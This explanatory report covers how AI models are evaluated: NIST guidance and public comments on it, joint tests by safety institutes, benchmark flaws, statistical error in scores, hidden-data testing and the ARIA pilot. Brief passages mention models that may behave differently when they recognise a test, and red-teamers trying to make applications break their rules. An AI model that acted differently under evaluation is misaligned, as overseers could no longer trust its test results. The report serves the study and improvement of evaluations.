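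The Princeton team also found that faulty answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. When an agent is right and confident but the key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. A tester could follow all the statistical advice in the draft and still publish misleading results because of errors in an answer key that someone else wrote.

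Civil rights groups objected instead that a well-run test can measure the wrong thing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied the draft guidance to models that recommended homes to prospective buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", in which buyers of different races hear about different neighbourhoods. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations co-signed, concludes that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering, so choosing carefully among them would not have helped.

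The groups wanted NIST to recommend tests for disparate treatment (different answers to otherwise identical requests from people of different protected groups) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group). They also asked for benchmarks in areas such as lending, criminal justice and child welfare, and for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

Such tests need the same care as the chemistry test. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race, and 30 pairs get different recommendations. If the tester also sends 200 pairs of identical requests, and 24 of those get different recommendations, most of the apparent bias may be randomness. The tester would then need to send more pairs and check whether the differences consistently disadvantaged one group. The Princeton researchers' demand for repeated runs is therefore useful to civil rights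 groups too.

In NFHA's trial, staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also pointed out that a company can withdraw the model that a tester uses as a judge, which breaks the test and makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. But the letter gives no scores, and a trial by one team can't show whether a second team following the same draft would reach the same result.

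Some of the groups' requests go beyond what AI 800-2 could do. For example, they wanted parts of it to be mandatory, but it is voluntary guidance. Their request for clearer advice on objectives fits the document much better, because a company can't sensibly use a chemistry score to choose a system for a housing authority.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that benchmark results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address those uses. A result may be good enough for choosing between two chatbots but not for denying a company a licence.

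It is unclear what NIST has done with these suggestions. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so outsiders mostly have to rely on those that commenters posted themselves. When NIST asked for comments in August on AI 200-2, another draft about evaluations, it said it might release them. If NIST published the AI 800-2 comments with a short reply to each main point, readers could tell whether it had rejected an idea or had not yet considered it.

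### The international version

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI hosted a meeting of members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later the network published eight points of agreement.

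Most of the points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* are general, such as that tests should have clear objectives and that other people should be able to repeat them. The paper also recommends that testers consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another. This recommendation matters more to an international group than to NIST. The group's members did not agree on how much detail to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

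The July guidance turned part of this agreement into instructions. It takes the same broad approach as AI 800-2 to choosing objectives and benchmarks, and it adopts three of the draft's design principles by name. The fourth, performance optimisation, appears as "capability elicitation" and has its own section. NIST said in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, including the draft, so this close match does not independently confirm that NIST's approach is right.

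The two documents differ in scope. AI 800-2 covers agents, while the NAAIMES guidance mostly refers readers elsewhere for them. It also leaves out how to build a benchmark and how to interpret results, although the last third of NIST's draft is about analysis and reporting. Its other exclusions are:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests that need a subject expert to judge whether the model works at a professional level
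- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of uplift
- open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test that is less tightly controlled than a benchmark

These exclusions cover much of the work that matters for national security. An assessor could use the guidance to measure a model's knowledge of chemistry, but would need other methods to find out whether its safeguards hold or whether it would help a novice make a weapon. NAAIMES acknowledges these limits. It says new assessors will probably run automated tests first, and suggests combining them with other methods.

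Members have not agreed on vocabulary. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole activity, but acknowledges that others call the set of tasks a benchmark and the whole activity an evaluation. A contract that requires "three evaluations" could therefore mean three sets of tasks or three complete studies.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members published papers on the open questions at about the same time. France's institute recommends that testers with little money first ask what decision the result will inform and which results would change it, then begin with cheap tests. Canada's wants as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions on chemical weapons. Singapore's discusses how to test whole systems in realistic conditions.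 The French advice would have helped Alice and Bob, who tested the model's chemistry without asking who wanted the results.

### Tests that several institutes ran together

Members of the network have also run three joint testing exercises, which should be better evidence on comparability than any guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates them to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

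In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method and techniques for making the model cheaper to run could both affect the results. If expert teams cooperating on one model had this problem, groups that publish scores separately are likely to have it more severely.

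The February 2025 exercise covered languages and cybersecurity. For the language part, institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, to test how two models responded to harmful requests. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The reliability of the automated judge also varied, which complicates that finding because a judge that misclassifies responses in Telugu can make a model look less safe in that language than it is.

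The July 2025 exercise tested agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. In the Singapore-led tests, institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. The participants were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores.

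People then graded the agents' behaviour too, but they could see the automated judges' verdicts. This probably saved time and may have drawn their attention to details they would have missed. It also makes agreement between people and judges less informative, because a tired grader may accept the automated verdict. Hiding the verdicts for a random fifth of cases would have shown how large this effect was.

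The exercises show that the testing method affects results, but they are less useful for estimating how much the results of independent testers would differ. When one institute tests in Korean and another in French, a gap between their scores could come from the language, the translation, the judge or the institute. The institutes also planned the work together, which probably removed some of the differences that would appear between laboratories working separately.

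A proficiency test like those NVLAP uses would be a better experiment, and could test the guidance itself. NAAIMES could ask every member to measure how well the same open-weight model answers graduate chemistry questions in English, following the guidance without consulting each other. If their scores ranged from 55% to 80%, the guidance would not be enough to make results comparable. The members could then repeat the test with a fixed benchmark, prompt and scoring rule. If the range shrank to three percentage points, they would know that most of the disagreement came from choices the guidance had left to them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, from November 2026, found no published joint exercise after the one on agents.

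### How many benchmarks meet basic criteria

Laboratories can agree on a score even when the benchmark is invalid. NIST gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy on maths problems, which a model could answer correctly by recognising familiar types of problem.

Research suggests weak benchmarks are common. Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Only 16% used statistical methods, such as uncertainty estimates, to compare models. About half set out to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition, and 27% used at least some material chosen for convenience.

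Building a benchmark from convenient material can cause subtle problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score does not show that a model can handle more awkward numbers. A chemistry benchmark drawn from written exams could have a similar problem, because exam questions tend to have one tidy answer, while research chemists often have to work out why a reaction failed.

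The review covered published papers, and a benchmark can be useful even if the statistical work in its paper is careless, because a tester can add uncertainty estimates later. A benchmark is much harder to fix if its designers never decided what to measure.

Benchmarks for agents have additional faults because their tasks and scoring are more complicated. NAAIMES refers testers of agents to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025), which found errors that could change an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In the airline part of τ-bench, for example, some tasks are requests that the airline's rules forbid, so leaving the database alone counts as success. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, so one that scores 40% may be only slightly better.

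Written guidance can fix some of these problems easily. Reporting uncertainty takes little extra work once the data exist, and running a do-nothing agent as a comparison takes an afternoon. Testers can also register their plans in advance, which NAAIMES considers good practice. That would stop them from settling on the 90% figure only after seeing the chemistry scores in the table above.

Guidance is less helpful when no good benchmark exists, as NFHA found with housing. Careful documentation can warn readers that a test is only loosely related to the question, but somebody still has to pay for a better test. Guidance also can't settle disagreements about what matters, such as whether a model is good enough for a pharmacy if its average accuracy is 66% but it is consistently right only 50% of the time.

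Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. NAAIMES recommends reporting any signs of this in the transcripts, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure that. Two laboratories could follow the same instructions and agree on a score that the model would not match in ordinary use. To discover this, they would need evidence from outside the benchmark, such as records of how often chemists using the model had to correct it.

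## How much uncertainty a benchmark score carries

A model that scores 70% on a 100-question benchmark will probably score slightly differently if it answers the same questions again. The score may change more if the tester replaces them with 100 new questions of the same kind. NIST AI 800-3, which staff at CAISI and ITL published in February 2026, covers how to estimate both kinds of error.

### Two kinds of accuracy

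*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark's own questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, so learners only have to know those answers. A university that wants a chemistry tutor needs to know generalised accuracy, because its students will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark. The best estimate of both is often the same number, such as 70%, but its error can be much larger for generalised accuracy.

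### The error in a score of 70%

Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets each of another 20 right half the time and never gets the other 20. Its expected score is 60 + 10 = 70 questions, or 70%.

The variation within questions comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). That is zero for the 80 questions the model answers consistently and 0.25 for the other 20, so the average across all 100 is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

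The variation between questions comes from some being harder for the model than others. It is the average squared distance between each question's probability and the overall 0.7:

0.6 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.16

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For n questions asked K times each:

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(within ÷ (n × K))
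- standard error of generalised accuracy = √((between + within ÷ K) ÷ n)

The formula for generalised accuracy follows from the analysis by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The between-question variance drops out for benchmark accuracy because the questions stay the same. In percentage points, the results are:

| Test | Total answers | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
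|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 1,000 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 similar questions, once each | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Asking the 100 questions a million times would still leave an error of 4.0 points in generalised accuracy. The tester would know almost exactly how the model does on those questions but would learn nothing about how it does on others, so repetition can't replace more questions. Testers are tempted to repeat anyway because model answers are usually cheap and expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that a set of 510 labelled contracts cost about $2 million to make.

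A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the method is sound, about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true value. With one attempt per question, the interval for this model is 66–74% for benchmark accuracy but 61–79% for generalised accuracy.

Testers can easily use the wrong formula. Most who report an error at all divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, which here gives 4.6 points. That is right for generalised accuracy but about twice as large as it should be for benchmark accuracy. A tester who has asked each question ten times might treat the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate questions and get 1.4 points, which is twice the true error for benchmark accuracy and about a third of it for generalised accuracy. Other testers run the benchmark several times and report how much the total varies, which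 captures only the within-question part of the error. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, for calculating its confidence intervals this way.

Testers also can't separate the two kinds of variation using a single run. A model that always gets the same 70 questions right would produce the same results as the one above, but its benchmark accuracy would have no chance error. To estimate the within-question variation, testers need at least two attempts per question.

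Some testers try to remove the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its answers are. Miller advises against this. If at temperature zero the model always gets ten of the 20 uncertain questions right and the other ten wrong, it still scores 70% and the error in generalised accuracy is still 4.6 points, but repeating the questions no longer reduces that error. The tester has also measured the model at a setting that customers may not use.

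### How a mixed model works

These formulas treat each AI model separately. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), a standard tool in biostatistics and educational testing, which analyse the answers of many AI models together. A simple version is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the probability that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. The left-hand side is the logit of p, which converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1 and 88% has a logit of 2. An AI model whose ability is 1 therefore has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1.

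The statistical model is called "mixed" because it usually treats the AI models' abilities as fixed and the questions' difficulties as random. Abilities are fixed because the tester wants to know about these particular AI models. The questions, however, stand for others like them, so the tester assumes that their difficulties come from a bell curve and uses software to estimate its width. NIST treats question difficulty as random.

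Which parts of a test to treat as random depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a mixed model to compare AI models that answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers. It treated the papers as random and the questions as fixed, which makes sense if the aim is to ask the same questions about other papers. Treating more things as fixed often makes the statistics look better, but only because it narrows the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three AI models to rate language learners' responses, and a measure of reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the calculation treated the three models as fixed. The higher figure applies only to those models, not to AI raters in general.

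An ability of 1 means little to a buyer, so the tester has to convert it back into a percentage. The tester works out the probability of a correct answer at every level of difficulty and averages over the bell curve of difficulties. As a simpler example, suppose questions have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 in equal numbers. An AI model with an ability of 1 has chances of 95%, 73% and 27% of answering them correctly, so its generalised accuracy is 65%. Using only the average difficulty, 0, would give 73%, which is too high.

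The mixed model can give narrower intervals than the simpler formulas because it uses more information and assumes more. It uses the answers of every AI model to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty, and it assumes a bell curve to fill in what the sample of questions doesn't show. If the assumptions are wrong, some of the narrowing is unjustified.

### What NIST found in 22 frontier models

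Keller and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where the researcher sets the true accuracy and can check whether the method recovers it. The mixed models gave correct estimates of generalised accuracy and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression. NIST adds the condition that the models must be "well specified", and a simulation can't show whether they meet it on a real benchmark.

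They then tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond's 198 science questions and on two other benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, a test of knowledge in several languages. On GPQA-Diamond the methods gave similar scores for each model but different intervals:

- For benchmark accuracy, the usual method gave much wider intervals than a method that uses repeated answers correctly.
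- For generalised accuracy, the usual method gave the widest intervals, repeated answers made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still.

Intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models differed clearly on the 198 questions but not on the broader set of questions. The usual formula gives a model that scores 80% on 198 questions an interval of about 74–86%, which can include the scores of several competing models.

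The mixed model also estimates how difficult each question was. Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, since questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and suitable for experts all had about the same median difficulty for the models. Difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different things difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a tester shouldn't assume that a model which answers "expert" questions can answer the easier ones.

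These estimates can also help find faulty questions. If the strongest models keep failing a question that weaker ones get right, someone should check the answer key. But Wang warns that when models answer inconsistently, a few attempts are not enough to show that the question is faulty. Wang also cites research in which item response theory, the branch of exam statistics this approach comes from, did not work well on AI benchmarks.

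Splitting a score's variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question can help a tester decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help more with the table problems, while repeating questions would be relatively more useful for the logic ones.

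Other data also suggest that questions vary much more than AI systems do. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) fitted a related statistical model and estimated a variance of 0.040 between questions on the same benchmark and 0.004 between systems. If two systems took different tests, one could therefore look better only because its questions were slightly easier. The paper also found a source of error that none of these intervals cover. Testers often reach a model through the developer's programming interface, while most people use a chatbot, and scores from the first do not reliably transfer to the second.

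### Assumptions that can fail

The formulas for generalised accuracy assume that the questions are a random sample of the wider set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists random sampling among the conditions that can justify drawing general conclusions from a benchmark. But benchmark designers rarely sample at random. GPQA-Diamond, for example, includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its questions might represent others that would pass the same filter, but they don't represent graduate science as a whole. The standard error doesn't measure the error this selection causes, and adding more questions chosen in the same way won't remove it.

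Questions also come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text or the same question in ten languages. Suppose the 100 questions in the worked example were 20 groups of five, and the model always got all five in a group right or all five wrong. The test would be only as informative as 20 independent questions, and the standard error after one attempt would be 10.2 points instead of 4.6. Real clusters are less extreme, but the effect can still be large. Miller found that, for Anthropic models, allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages. It added only about 10% on another reading test.

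Testers can correct for clusters of related questions if they know which questions belong together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a benchmark that makes many versions of each maths problem from a template, and resampled whole templates rather than individual answers. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, groups prompts by the similarity of their text when the clusters are unlabelled. This is sensible, but it can miss questions that look different and depend on the same fact.

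The equation may also be wrong. The simple version above predicts that a weak model will get almost none of the hardest questions right, even though guessing among GPQA-Diamond's four possible answers should get about 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a version that accounts for guessing by setting a minimum probability of a correct answer. The simple version also uses a single number for ability, although one model may be better at physics and another at chemistry.

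Even a specialist can misjudge uncertainty by leaving a source of variation out of a statistical model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Its first mixed model allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30 points. The omission made the results look less precise than they were, but omitting clusters when estimating a single language model's accuracy can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

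NIST points out that mixed models allow some checks of their assumptions. Those checks can show, for example, that question difficulties don't follow a bell curve, but not that the benchmark's designers left out a whole type of question.

### The case for simpler methods

Much of the benefit of better statistics comes from old, simple methods. *evalci* (2026) describes every routine in its software for comparing models as "decades old". In the study by Mandujano Reyes, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question gave a standard error of 1.28 points, almost the same as the corrected mixed model's. Anyone with the question-level results can repeat that calculation in a spreadsheet, which is useful when a company might want to challenge an official result.

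Simple methods need some care with small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The interval fails completely when a model gets every question right, because the standard error is then zero. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, avoids this problem and gives 84–100% for a model that gets 20 out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that it did about as well as Bayesian methods for one model on independent questions, but not when questions came in clusters.

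Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI argue in *HiBayES* that conventional standard errors are too narrow and encourage overconfidence. They instead use a Bayesian mixed model, which builds in prior expectations about plausible scores. One of their own examples does not support their claim about standard errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right, and their method gave a 95% interval of 44–49%, while the conventional 95% interval is 44–50%. The conventional error bars look much narrower in their chart because it shows one standard error for the conventional method and a 95% interval for theirs.

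Luettgau and colleagues' argument is stronger for tests of agents, where a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and testers may have fewer than 20 results for each type of task. A mixed model can then use results from related tasks to make the estimate more stable. But someone has to check that the calculation worked properly, which the researchers themselves consider demanding.

*We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of AI 800-3, lists the conditions in which mixed models are most suitable, including small benchmarks, tests of many AI models, and cases where the tester wants to know about question difficulty or sources of variation. An official tester with data on 22 models meets several of these conditions. A hospital choosing between two products usually doesn't, and would do better to put the effort into writing more questions. Official testers could reasonably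 publish the simple interval alongside the mixed-model one, so readers can see how much the uncertainty estimate depends on the extra assumptions.

### When two models' intervals overlap

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good, because the difference between their scores may still be statistically significant. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, explains that a formal test will find a difference at the usual 5% level if two 95% intervals don't overlap, and may find one even if they do. If two scores come from separate samples and each has a standard error of 4.6 points, the intervals overlap until the scores are 18 points apart, but the formal test finds a difference at about 13. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap matched a 5% test much better.

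It is better to calculate an interval for the difference directly, particularly when both models have answered the same questions. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 78. Their separate intervals, 61–79% and 70–86%, overlap a lot. But the conclusion depends on which questions each model got right:

| | Only A right | Only B right | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
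| Models fail on mostly the same questions | 2 | 10 | 1 to 15 points |
| Models fail on mostly different questions | 15 | 23 | −4 to 20 points |

B is probably better if the models mostly fail on the same questions, but if they don't, B could be anywhere from slightly worse to far better. A buyer who sees only the two totals can't tell which case applies, so it is worth asking the tester for results on each question.

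Asking each question many times helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must score 11 points apart for the simplest statistical test to distinguish them. Matching the results by question and averaging many answers reduces this to 2–4 points.

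Small benchmarks can't reliably distinguish models that perform almost equally well. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming no randomness within questions and a moderate correlation between the models. But those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the calculation, so the answer should be about 727. On the same assumptions, the smallest gap that GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions could reliably detect is just under 6 points.

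Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding false differences. The 22 models in NIST's study form 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 12 false differences on average. Of the 15 pairs that Mandujano Reyes compared, five differed significantly on the ordinary test, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. In the corrected mixed model, two of those three were still significant and the third narrowly missed. The data usually don't support ranking every model from first to last.

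If the interval for the difference includes zero, a buyer should treat the ranking as unsettled and choose on price, security or a trial with the buyer's own tasks. Showing that two models are practically equal takes more evidence. The buyer has to decide what difference would matter, say 3 points, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3. Luettgau and colleagues use a looser rule, under which two models are equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By that rule, a model that gets 5 out of 10 questions right would be equivalent to one that gets 600 out of 1,000, because a score based on only 10 questions has such a wide interval.

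A regulator usually has to compare a model with a threshold rather than with another model. Suppose restrictions apply to models that can complete at least 60% of a certain kind of hacking task, and a model completes 58 out of 100. The interval for generalised accuracy is about 48–68%, so the regulator can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. The rule should specify in advance what happens then. If missing a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one, the regulator could require the upper end of the interval to be below 60%, and let the developer pay for more tasks if it thinks the result is unfair. Checking the upper end also helps when a small test gives a reassuring result. A model that tries 20 different dangerous tasks once each and fails them all scores 0%, but the Wilson interval extends up to 16%.

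## Whether hidden data and tests with people measure more than public benchmarks

A confidence interval doesn't account for whether a model has already seen the questions, or whether those questions resemble what people will use the model for. NIST is trying to address these problems with tests on unpublished data, tests that include human users, and guidance on measuring how much better people work with AI than without it.

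### How public benchmarks lose value

Test questions can leak into training data by accident. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where questions from a popular benchmark appear in its own files, in papers that quote samples and in forum discussions of the answers. Filters catch exact copies but often miss translations and paraphrases. In *Branching Out*, a NIST paper, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) call such leakage contamination and note that it inflates scores.

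Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right without memorising any answers, but it has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. Its score is 25 + 0.75 × 60 = 70%, and testers can't detect the memorisation from the score alone. They can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, though the strongest models showed little sign of a drop. Memorisation can therefore distort comparisons between models even when it barely raises the scores of the best ones.

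Scores also bunch together at the top as models improve. If six of the 200 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 97%. Two models that score 95% and 96% are only two questions apart, and the higher scorer may just have matched more of the key's wrong answers.

Developers make this worse when they aim for the score. A company can train a model on thousands of exercises like those in a famous benchmark, and the model will improve at that kind of exercise without getting much better at anything a customer wants. Most benchmarks also test models on one clear question at a time, while real users are vague, change their minds and sometimes believe wrong answers.

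### Unpublished data: the AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. NIST announced the program on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August as the start of testing.

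Outside organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. In its road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests eventually, but it will add very few in the first phase and will choose early data providers partly by how easy their tests are to set up.

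The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take in text and an image and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

| Field | Work that the test relates to | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Tuning quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Checking genetic variants for reference datasets | 10,000 | Average error rate |
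| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

These tests are large for expert benchmarks. A model with a 10% error rate on 10,000 independent trials would have a 95% confidence interval of only about ±0.6 percentage points, though the interval should be wider if many of the images come from the same few genomes.

The public safety metric takes some explaining. A detection cost function usually has this form:

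cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share without one)

Suppose 2% of images show an emergency. Model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images, while model B misses 4% and raises false alarms on 15%. If a miss counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, A has the lower weighted error per image, 0.149 against 0.187. If a miss counts as 100 times as bad, B has the lower weighted error, 0.227 against 0.249. A fire service that uses a different weighting from the test would need to see both error rates.

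A developer enters a model by accepting a participation agreement and making the model work with NIST's programming interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. This could let a police force contribute footage it could never publish, without the clearances that a classified benchmark requires.

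NIST posts the results for every submitted system on a leaderboard, which lists the submitting organisation, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. A developer can decline to enter, but if it enters, it can't keep a bad result private as it could if CAISI tested an unreleased model in confidence.

At launch, AITE could be judged only by scores from a single open-source model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". Those scores are enough to show that the system runs. Most of the effort goes into building each dataset and writing its test plan, so each additional model should take fairly little work.

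### How long hidden data stay hidden

How long the data stay secret depends mainly on where the models run. NIST can run any open-weight model on its own computers, as it does with face recognition software. But developers rarely give outsiders the weights of their best commercial models. If NIST had to send its 10,000 genome images to a developer's servers, the developer could record them all during the first test. It wouldn't have the answers, but it could pay experts to label the images and then train on them. An agreement can forbid this, but NIST would struggle to detect a breach.

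NIST's road map sets no date for retiring a dataset. A cautious tester would assume that data are no longer secret once they have been sent to an outside server. The tester could withhold a random half of the images for a year, then test new models on both halves. If the models did clearly better on the half already used, that would suggest a leak.

Privacy software might eventually help. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, which makes software for analysing data without its owner handing it over, and NIST expects their work to meet the security needs of both developers and data owners. But this is difficult to do with models as large as the ones people most want to test.

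Developers can also learn a little about hidden data from published scores. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 10%, to a test with 3,000 questions, the highest score will be about one percentage point above the average by luck alone. If AITE becomes popular, it will need a limit on repeat submissions like the one in the face recognition tests.

Even a perfectly hidden test can be a poor guide to how well a model will do real work. Recognising an emergency in a still image, for example, is only a small part of a dispatcher's job. NIST describes the first tasks as basic abilities and warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

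### Adding people: the ARIA pilot

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), also from the Information Technology Laboratory, has people talk to AI applications. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how well such complex systems perform.

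*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for something more serious. In the first, applications had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, they planned meals around users' dietary needs, and in the third, they gave travel advice without making things up. The substitutes are convenient and ethical, but an application's success at withholding a plot may be weak evidence that it would withhold dangerous information about pathogens.

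NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In model testing, an engineer ran a short script. The meal planner's had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.
- In red-teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
- In field testing, 19 people used the applications for their own purposes until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

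Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues, and produced 1,582 annotations. The scoring turned every annotation and questionnaire answer into a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. It combined the scores in steps. For field testing of the television application, the annotators' questions averaged 3.58 and the users' answers came to 5.00, so the field testing score was the mean of the two, 4.29. The overall score is the highest of the three kinds of test. The appendices from NIST (2025) give example scores for three of the applications:

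| Test | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns do not rank the applications, because each application did a different task and the scores come without any measure of uncertainty. But within each column, the three kinds of test gave clearly different results. A tester who had run only the scripts would have thought the television application fairly safe and missed how dissatisfied its users were.

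The meal planner had the opposite result. Its users gave it a risk score of only 2.03, but its overall score was 6.30 because it did badly on the scripted test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may respond poorly to automated prompts, or that the script may be unlike real meal planning. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Using the highest score as the overall score is cautious, but here it gave a few prompts about hamburgers more weight than all the results from human testers. The average of the three tests would have been 4.2.

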